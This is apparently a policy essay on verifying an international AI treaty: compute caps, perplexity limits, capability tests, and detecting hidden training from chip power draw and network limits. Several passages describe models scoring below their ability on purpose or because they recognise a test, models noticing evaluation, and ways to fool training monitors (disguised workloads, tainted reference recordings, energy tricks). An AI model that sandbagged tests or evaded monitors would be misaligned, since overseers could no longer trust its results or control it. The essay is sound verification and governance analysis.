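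Experiments are getting bigger, which makes a cap more effective. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the total compute used in experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew by about 2.1. Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3 a year, so researchers chose to spend more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might start to slow progress. But researchers will use the compute they have, so the trend doesn't show how much they need. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

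Gaps in the data bias the estimate in different directions. Papers describe the experiments that worked, so the totals leave out failures, early exploration and often the later work that confirmed an idea at full scale. They also leave out the earlier research an idea rests on. Discovery therefore takes more compute than estimated, which makes a cap more effective than it looks. The data also exclude private innovations at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which might have needed more compute, and post-training, where experiments have usually needed less. DeepSeek's habit of citing its own work skews the sample slightly, since five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 are its own.

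### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Barnett counts all the innovations equally, although some were worth far more than others. If the valuable ones need large runs, a cap that blocks half the innovations could block nearly all the progress.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measure the value of an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same performance

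A gain of 2 means that an innovation achieves the same result with half the compute. The researchers call an innovation compute-independent if its gain is similar at small and large scale. They call it compute-dependent if it helps large models a lot but helps small ones little or even harms them.

They tested both kinds on small language models. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5: layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range), rotary embeddings (which encode word order) and FlashAttention (which makes better use of a chip's memory). The compute-dependent techniques made small models worse than the baseline, but matched it as the models grew. For the largest gains, they relied on published results. They estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. For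 mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of a large network work on each piece of text, they estimated about 7, with the greatest benefits in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Josephson (2025), a member of the team, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain and take large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Restricting hardware would therefore slow progress a good deal without stopping it.

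The amount of compute that counts as large here is still below the ban level. The published results behind the estimate for the transformer come from translation models, and the bigger of the two transformers took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine with eight 2017-era chips. One H100 at 40% utilisation would finish them in 28 hours. So the most valuable innovation on the list was discovered and shown to beat its rivals with less than a two-hundredth of the compute at which the MIRI draft would require reporting. Mixture of experts does better with more compute, but 10²³ FLOP is still a tenth of the ban level.

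A later example is Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights. It came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, and developers have since used it to train frontier-scale models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent innovation in small experiments. Someone still has to recognise its value at that scale, where it may look useless. Davidson made an earlier version of this objection, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal which ideas will do well at scale. Under the draft, clusters of that size could exist only in monitored facilities. This restriction would hamper a secret research group more than Barnett's count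 suggests, though a state could still test its ideas openly in small declared runs and keep the results secret.

Compute-dependence also helps a cap, because a technique that helps only above 10²⁵ FLOP is no use to a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. Strictly, A depends on the size of the run as well as the year, and its value at the cap is what matters for a treaty.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how this affects estimates of g. In 2025 a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and works out that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, which makes the new methods about three times as efficient. But the company changed the scale along with the methods. Suppose it runs the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result. The gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. Over three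 years, that yearly gain would compound to a factor of about 16, compared with 27 for a yearly gain of three.

Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. A treaty could make the correction larger, because it would hold compute fixed for years at a level far below today's largest runs. At that level, some of the techniques developers now rely on would lose part of their advantage as soon as the treaty took effect.

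Progress is still possible at small scale. Josephson's team held the training data fixed, but Patel and Han's results suggest that better data gave most of the gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a scale that a treaty would be unlikely to forbid. Josephson's team also left out post-training and methods that improve a finished model while it answers questions.

### How long a cap would last

Suppose the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's bet is only just right, and 10²⁴ FLOP is barely too little for superintelligence with the methods available at signing. Unreported runs of 10²² FLOP then stay safe until efficiency has risen a hundredfold, when each becomes worth 10²⁴ at signing. In general, a margin of M lasts

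t = log M ÷ log g

years, and the table gives the result for M = 100.

| Assumption | Yearly growth g | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Cap needed after three years to hold capability constant | Time until a hundredfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only model design improves, at the small-scale rate Patel and Han found | 1.24 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²³ | 21 years |
| The cap halves the historical rate | 1.7 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 8 years |
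| Design and data improve at the small-scale rate | 1.9 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 7 years |
| Historical estimate | 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 years |
| Rumoured rate inside companies | 10 | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2 years |

Halving the historical rate means halving its logarithm, so g falls from 3 to √3. This would happen if a cap blocked half of all innovations and every innovation contributed equally. If the blocked innovations contributed more than the rest, the cap would last longer.

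The first row is too optimistic for a cap alone, because people would keep improving their data. It could describe a treaty that also stopped most research, if anyone could check that the research had stopped. The other rows may also be too optimistic, since all but the last assume that research continues at roughly the old pace or slower. The draft lets today's models keep running, and if METR is right that AI caused most of the speedup at Anthropic, those models would keep helping researchers without any forbidden training runs. It seems safer to plan for a cap that lasts two to four years than for one that lasts ten.

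### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The parties could agree in advance to lower the cap as efficiency rises, setting it after t years at

C(t) = C(0) ÷ gᵗ

Those setting the cap would have to know g beforehand, and errors compound each year. If they plan for a g of three and the true figure is ten, the cap after three years is 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, but that much compute can then achieve what took 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing, 37 times the level they meant to hold. If they plan for ten and the true figure is three, the cap after three years is 37 times lower than it needs to be and bans a lot of harmless work.

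Negotiators could measure efficiency every year and adjust the cap instead of guessing. They could use Davidson's comparison at constant compute, which would mean training a model at the cap with the newest methods and working out how much compute the methods of the signing year would need to match it. Inspectors would need a test that neither set of methods had been tuned for, and the comparison would have to include data and post-training as well as model design. Inspectors would also need access to the newest methods. Anthropic invited METR in but would not let it publish this kind of information, and a state has more reason than a company to hide its best ideas from a rival. The measurement would cover only declared methods, so secret research would make the official value of A too low and the cap too high. Negotiators could add a margin for that, but they can't determine from the public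 evidence how large it should be.

Each reduction in the cap would also require stricter chip rules. At the faster, 8-bit rate, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would reach a cap of 3.7 × 10²² in 27 days, instead of the two years it needs for 10²⁴. To keep that time at two years, the parties would have to lower the limit on unmonitored hardware from 16 H100s to the equivalent of about 0.6 of an H100, which a few high-end gaming cards can match.

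## Limits set on the trained model instead of on compute

A treaty could limit how good a trained model may be instead of limiting compute. For example, the parties could set the limit at the pretraining loss that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP reaches with the methods of the signing year. As methods improve, smaller runs would reach that loss, so the permitted compute would fall along the schedule C(0) ÷ gᵗ without anyone having to know g.

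*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had assumed that Anthropic used far more compute. Most of these models therefore seem to fall below the threshold in California's SB 53, which strengthens the case for setting limits on the trained model instead of on compute.

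### Pachocki's common limits

The current debate began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's Pachocki published the company's loss figures and suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss. A correct token adds 0.11 to the total before averaging if the model gave it a probability of 90%, 0.69 if 50%, and 4.6 if 1%.

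Pachocki thinks this number measures something basic, because predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 could store text at one bit per token. He argues that most of modern AI consists of ways to use the intelligence that comes from training better compressors. If new abilities mostly appear when compression improves, a limit on perplexity can hold back even those no one predicted. The limit also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

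GPT-4o, released in 2024, scores about 0.90 on OpenAI's test of its own code. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between scores of 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects that by then today's methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and models will notice more often that they are being tested.

Developers would therefore promise not to go below a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Once developers met the milestone, a second limit would replace the first. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The passage doesn't specify the limit or who would judge whether a company had met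 the milestone, and OpenAI employees told critics that they weren't making a specific proposal yet.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone could justify lifting such a limit soon, because even if it were safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that. Companies that wanted to resume would have a reason to choose an easy milestone, so the agreement would need to describe the milestone in detail before anyone came near the limit.

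*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists and answers four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. One is that companies' figures are hard to compare, partly because companies cut text into tokens differently. GPT-3 uses about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one model cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other cuts it into 1,300, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while the second has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and appears to be in the dangerous window.

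Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignores this difference would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by characters instead of tokens gives the two models in the example the same score. Davidmanheim's complaint is more that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rival to explain why the first draft is unfair.

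The choice of test text seems to have little effect on the results. Toby Ord objected that newer models train more on code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured a set of public models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and found similar results on all three. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set quite easily.

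Loss also doesn't measure what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor on this test is 0.6, going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the loss that better training could still remove, but if the floor is 0.3, the same step removes only a twentieth. Negotiators would have to choose a limit without knowing the floor. Larsen and colleagues aren't much troubled by either problem, because they think developers should slow down now, wherever they are on the scale.

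Pachocki's remaining difficulty is that models also improve after pretraining, and this one is much more serious.

### GPT-4o and o3

Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. This was the main objection of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in his reply to Pachocki on 4 December. His evidence combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column of the table applies an invented limit of 0.89.

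| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score | Would a limit of 0.89 have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | No |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | Yes |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability, and much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, but allowed the stronger o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. As Faisal quotes him, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, so a model with a high loss may still be capable.

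Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using 19 reasoning models with open weights (which anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its perplexity before post-training. With perplexity held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) happened without any improvement in perplexity. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of AI progress.

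Ivanov doesn't claim that it holds for them, and there are reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more people and chips into post-training. The sample also begins after reasoning models arrived, so it leaves out jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o3. The limit wouldn't block another advance of that size.

Larsen and colleagues worry that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outdoes human AI researchers. Such a system could probably build smarter ones despite the cap. A treaty could add a compute limit on post-training, as the MIRI draft does for older models, but better post-training methods would weaken that limit, as better algorithms weaken any compute limit.

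Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. He published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's, though only the shapes of the two curves are comparable because each company uses its own test data. A limit on loss would miss reinforcement learning and push companies to do more of it, and he considers that stage riskier than pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its models' recent misbehaviour. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss alone could produce models that are less capable but also less well behaved.

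### How developers could game the measure

Under a perplexity limit, a developer would want a bad score. Test designers usually have to guard against inflated scores, which are much harder to get.

Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example to show how easily a capable model could comply with a limit on perplexity. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it gives zero probability to any token that contains a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite and would satisfy any required minimum.

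A developer could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose one token makes up 1% of the test text and a model predicts it almost perfectly. The developer then trains the model to give this token a probability of one in a million. Each appearance now adds 13.8 to the total loss, and the average loss rises by about 0.14. At the pace that Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI since February 2026, that would undo almost eleven months of progress. If the model has another way to write the same thing, it has lost hardly any ability. Kaplan says ordinary training choices can also worsen the loss with almost no harm to the finished model.

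An auditor who examined the loss token by token would notice such a crude trick. To catch subtler ones, Larsen and colleagues say auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets. They might also need to train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer had hidden come back quickly. Both checks require access to a company's most valuable secrets.

Even honest auditors with full access could disagree about what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in a passage. Either could worsen next-token perplexity as a side effect, and the company could have a good technical reason for either. A company might also choose training data that raises perplexity in a way that a little extra training can't reverse. The auditor would then have to judge why the company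 made the choice, which can't be determined by measuring the model.

Stein-Perlman considers perplexity far too easy to game. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are worse, but accepts that a developer could easily sabotage the score on a known dataset. An obvious precaution is for the third party to keep its test text secret and replace it often. This would stop a developer from targeting particular passages, but not from handicapping the model on code or English in general. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and the parties to amend the rules as they learn. This seems plausible for a few American companies with embedded auditors. Rival states would find it harder, because each amendment would need the consent of the state that had just exploited the gap in the rules.

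### Progress that builds up unused

Overhang is progress that builds up under a limit and can take effect quickly if the limit ends. A perplexity limit creates overhang in training methods. Developers are not allowed to train a pretrained model beyond the limit, but they can keep looking for better training methods and testing them in runs too small to reach it.

Suppose the limit lasts two years and pretraining efficiency triples each year. When the limit ends, the same chips provide nine times the effective compute they did at the start. Models that would have appeared one after another over two years could appear within months, leaving less time to study each one before the next. Progress speeds up in the same way if a company breaks the agreement, or if a spy steals the unused methods for a country that never signed. Stein-Perlman expects that Chinese theft would probably end the arrangement.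 Kaplan raises the problem too, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

A fixed compute cap lets developers use better algorithms as soon as they find them, so fewer unused ideas pile up, but capability keeps rising. A perplexity limit blocks that part of the rise, but developers could still make those gains if the limit were lifted. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI builds up some potential for later gains. Companies that move chips from AI research to other work can move them back, and companies that must wait before using a new model have a more capable model when the wait ends. A perplexity limit builds up slightly less of this potential than a limit on overall capability would, because companies can keep using what they learn about post-training.

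The paper still favours the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. An overhang makes the limit harmful on balance only if the later rush does more damage than the earlier delay prevented. That rush may never come, since the parties could keep the limit or relax it gradually. The paper treats the gap around post-training as a reason to add further limits, and expects a first standard to make those easier to add. It concedes that a perplexity limit might crowd out better ideas but considers this unlikely to outweigh the benefit. The paper would favour the proposal much more strongly if the proposal also restricted pretraining research, which would stop unused methods from accumulating.

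This is a reasonable defence of a slowdown that companies adopt for a few months, which is the case Larsen and colleagues chose to analyse. It is a weaker defence of a treaty meant to last until superintelligence is safe, because the longer the treaty holds, the more a state gains by leaving. At a factor of three per year, the stored-up efficiency would be 243-fold after five years, and a single state that left the treaty could use all of it.

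### Limits based on capability tests

Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete measure. Kaplan named some in his reply four days later. He would track a model's overall capability after all training, using an index such as Epoch's, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. The measures could accompany Amodei's proposed waiting period.

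Companies already write capability thresholds into their safety frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how they specify in advance which abilities would be dangerous, test for them, and use the results to help decide whether to develop or release a model. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker.

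Tests like this measure the dangers people fear much more directly than perplexity does, and testing the finished model includes the effects of reinforcement learning. On Kaplan's figures, a capability limit of 145 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5, which is the right result. But testers have to think of a danger before they can test for it, and Pachocki argues for perplexity because of the abilities nobody has thought of. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, because its developer trained it to or because it recognises the test. Although a strong result proves that a model has an ability, a weak one may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out.

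Kaplan's measure of AI's contribution to research may be the most relevant to superintelligence, but it is also the hardest to estimate precisely. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from a 1.3-fold to a threefold speedup. If a treaty set its limit at a twofold speedup, a government accused of breaking it could dispute the finding for years.

### Why chips cannot reveal a violation

A cluster performs about the same number of operations a day whatever training method the developer uses. But whether the trained model's loss is legal depends on the code and the data, which an inspector can't determine from the number of chips or the building's power supply. An inspector who can see only the hardware can therefore roughly enforce a compute cap, but can't enforce a limit on loss or capability at all. To enforce such a limit, someone has to run the model on the test text or check a trustworthy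 record of that test.

An honest developer would have little trouble complying with a limit on loss. It can forecast the final loss from small runs, monitor the loss as it falls, and stop before crossing the limit. Inspectors at a declared site could ask for the forecast and could also test copies of the model during training. A limit on capability is harder to stay within, because reinforcement learning comes last and nobody can be sure how much capability it will add.

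If the developer isn't honest, the other parties learn of the violation only once the forbidden model exists. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model was well ahead of Anthropic's best public one. The public saw the figures because Anthropic chose to publish them. A state that had secretly trained such a model could copy the weights and run them elsewhere before any inspector arrived. Violating a compute cap takes time as well as chips, so inspectors who find the site halfway through the training run can stop it before it crosses the threshold.

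The two kinds of limit could be combined, with compute determining which runs inspectors examine and loss or capability determining which of those may continue. Inspectors can't test every model, so runs below some level of compute would have to be exempt from reporting. That level must be low enough that no exempt run can reach the forbidden loss. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach that loss, so it would weaken this rule as it would weaken a compute cap. If reaching the loss limit takes 10²⁴ FLOP at signing, the MIRI draft's reporting level would again stay low enough for only two to four years.

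## Telling training from other computing by outside measurements

If a treaty lets people go on using today's models, declared data centres will keep running, and inspectors will have to find out whether the chips are being used for training or only for running models (inference). Reading the code would show which, but few states would let a rival read it. Without access to the software, inspectors can still measure the electricity the chips use, limit the speed of the connections between them, or make the owner wipe the chips' memory at intervals. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is working on power analysis, memory wipes and devices that record network traffic. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that outsiders might want proved, starting with the claim that a set of chips does only inference.

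### The current a chip draws

Training repeats a short cycle. The chip runs some text through the model, works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change, and then changes the weights. Inference needs only the first step. The weight update is the easiest step to recognise from outside, because the chip draws less power when it is mostly moving numbers in and out of memory instead of multiplying them.

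Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that had learned from labelled traces sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models missing from its examples. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98% accuracy using the power, temperature and activity readings that chips report about themselves. But an owner who controls the software can falsify those readings, though not readings from the verifier's own probe.

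Both methods did worse when the owner disguised the training in a way that was missing from the examples. Against the hardest disguise, detection fell to 43% with the chips' own readings and to between 48% and 88% with the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp brought detection back to at least 98% by adding a separate test for the weight update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. Still, a verifier can't collect examples of disguises that nobody has thought of.

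*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided this problem by fitting a model only to permitted work. The owner declares everything the chip will do, the verifier records the current while the chip does it, and anything unlike those recordings counts as suspicious. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and scored each by how little it resembled permitted work. A window counted as suspicious if it scored higher than 95% of a separate set of permitted windows.

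This method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although the model had never been fitted to any of it. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor over a day's recordings, with an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked suspicious. The recordings included episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among ordinary answers. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

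### From one chip to 100,000

If each chip gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would have about 11,400 an hour, or three every second, which is more than any inspectorate could investigate.

The true rate could be far from that, because one alarm is too little data for a precise estimate. If alarms occur independently, a single alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible (at 95% confidence) with anything from one every two weeks to one every 95 minutes. For 100,000 chips, that is between about 290 and 63,000 alarms an hour.

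The false-alarm rate for busy chips is even less certain. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the false alarm came while it was idle. The monitor raised no false alarms during the 28 minutes the chip spent generating answers, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate for that work could still be as high as 6.3 per hour, or 630,000 per hour across the site. The test day included no prompt reading. A commercial data centre keeps most of its chips busy, so its number of false alarms would depend mainly on the busy-chip rate.

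Inspectors would not have to investigate every alarm, though. A run that reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in a month needs about 1,000 H100s, and each would be in alarm for most of that month. The idle chip was in false alarm at most about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, about 100 out of 100,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment, rarely the same ones for long, so 1,000 chips in alarm for most of a month would stand out.

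That reasoning fails if something triggers alarms on many chips at once. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the method flagged all of it, so a company that introduced a new kind of service without declaring it could trigger alarms throughout the building. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during harmless non-AI computing, and it flagged a run that calculated weight updates and threw them away. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which isn't an accusation.

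### Who watches the reference recording

If the reference omits a permitted activity entirely, the failure is obvious. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

Training in the reference is more dangerous, because the monitor still appears to work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. Detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero, and no extra alarms revealed the problem. Testing the monitor with a burst of ordinary training would not have revealed it either, since the monitor still flagged more than 99% of that training. An honest mistake can do similar damage. When Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but left it out of the recordings that defined permitted work, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes.

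Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. Several sessions are needed because a monitor using a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. But to be sure that a chip isn't training during the recording, somebody has to know what software it is running, which the probe was supposed to make unnecessary. The probe does limit this problem to a few supervised sessions, after which it can monitor the chip without anyone looking at the code. An owner with many models and frequent updates, though, would need new sessions often.

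Kimpson also used only one chip and one small model. The disguises weren't tuned to beat this monitor, but a state that wanted to cheat would tune them.

### One meter for a whole building

A meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper than 100,000 probes. It could detect training because chips that train one model together usually all compute at the same time, then all pause to exchange updates, about once a second. Their power draw drops by around 30% during each pause, so the building's consumption rises and falls at the same rate.

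The rhythm of a training run's power draw changes as chips heat up or cables get congested. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, track it with a technique used in sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to follow a faint signal as its frequency drifts. In their simulations, two power readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

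They also simulated eight ways of disturbing the beat, and only one did much to hide it. At its strongest, that method hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of observation still exposed 87% of such runs. In a very small experiment with real training, it also took 93% more compute to reach the same loss. If the same overhead applied to large models, a cheater with 1,000 H100s would need nearly two months for a training run that normally takes one.

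These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulated data centre. The researchers generated the power traces from equations and had to devise the inference half themselves because they had no published model to work from. Bulk inference can also draw power in a regular rhythm. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out that rhythm, and finding one wouldn't prove that an operator was hiding training, because operators already install such equipment to protect the grid. A second meter on the battery would still detect the rhythm. The method also looks only for training in which all the chips work in step.

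A training threshold is also difficult to enforce this way because inspectors cannot tell from a beat how large a run is. The MIRI draft allows approved runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with an approved run, the meter would detect training every day, and inspectors would have to find out whether there was more of it than the owner had declared.

Total energy might seem to answer that, since every operation uses some. The trouble is that operations don't all use the same amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on what an owner could hide from a perfect meter:

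hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × d + energy uncertainty in overheads) ÷ c

Here d is the difference between the most and the least energy that a declared operation might use, and c is the least energy that a hidden operation might use. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied, so d is 1.09. An 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 trillionths. An owner can therefore do the declared work with numbers that take little energy to multiply, let the verifier assume it used a lot, and use the difference for hidden operations.

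The worst case for the verifier is declared work that fills 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The energy saved is then enough for hidden operations equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 90% of that capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle energy use leaves room for another 26%. The total of 116% is possible because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. This estimate takes the worst value of every quantity at once, and possibly no real schedule can combine them. When the researchers tried to hide work, they managed 41%.

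The bound falls to 5.9% if the verifier has several advantages, including the ability to re-run the declared work, a way to observe the chip's clock speed, and an assumption about what kind of work is being hidden. Nobody can yet observe the clock speed reliably from outside. Even at 5.9%, the uncounted computing at a site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days, if the figure carried over to a site that large. A verifier can use a power meter to help show that a site is training, but not to enforce a limit on how much.

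### Slowing the network

In large-scale training, each group of chips works on different text and calculates its own update to the model. An update contains a number for every weight, so it is about as big as the model. The groups must combine their updates before they go on, or their copies of the model will drift apart. During inference, a rack (a cabinet of perhaps 100 chips) holds a complete model and only needs to receive questions and send answers.

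Nobody can observe this difference from outside the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that training updates travel on the internal network, while the outside connections carry only modest, irregular traffic. A verifier therefore has to enter the building and put limits on the internal cables.

If an update to a model with a trillion parameters (weights) uses one byte for each, the update is 10¹² bytes. A fast cable between racks carries about 400 gigabytes a second, so it delivers the update in 2.5 seconds. If the verifier limits each rack to 10 megabytes a second, delivery takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The calculation behind each update might take 10 seconds, so the limit would make ordinary training about 10,000 times slower.

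Limiting each rack to 10 megabytes a second would hardly affect inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* starts from the 480 trillion tokens a month that Google was processing in late 2025 on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. That is about 6,000 tokens a second, or 20 kilobytes, for each rack of 100 H100-equivalents. The limit is 500 times that rate.

Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the more promising options to allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Each group could still run models that answer text questions, but the groups could not efficiently train one model together. This would require physical access and small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. Plan A, the proposed US–China deal, would remove the fast network between racks altogether.

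### Training with less communication

Developers have already found ways to train over slow connections, for reasons unrelated to treaties. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants around the world trained together over the internet. Each participant trained a separate copy for 30 steps, then sent only the largest changes in each small block of weights, rounded to a few bits, and carried what it had left out into the next round. The participants then all applied the average of these changes and continued from the same point.

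In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method, participants training a model with 8 billion parameters spent about 12 seconds exchanging changes for every four and a half minutes of computing, on connections no faster than a good office line.

In the Covenant run, compression made each message 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit update. For a trillion parameters, a full update would be 4 terabytes and a compressed one 27 gigabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would compute for five minutes and then transmit for 46 minutes. Training would be roughly ten times slower, instead of 10,000 times.

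| Limit per rack | Time to send a full update (1 byte per weight) | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown with compressed updates every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s (fast cable) | 2.5 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | none |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | about 10 times |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 3 days | about 900 times |

100,000 H100s running at the slower of the two assumed rates can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. A tenfold slowdown extends that to three days, which is little help unless inspectors are already on site. Under the stricter limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the same run would take most of a year.

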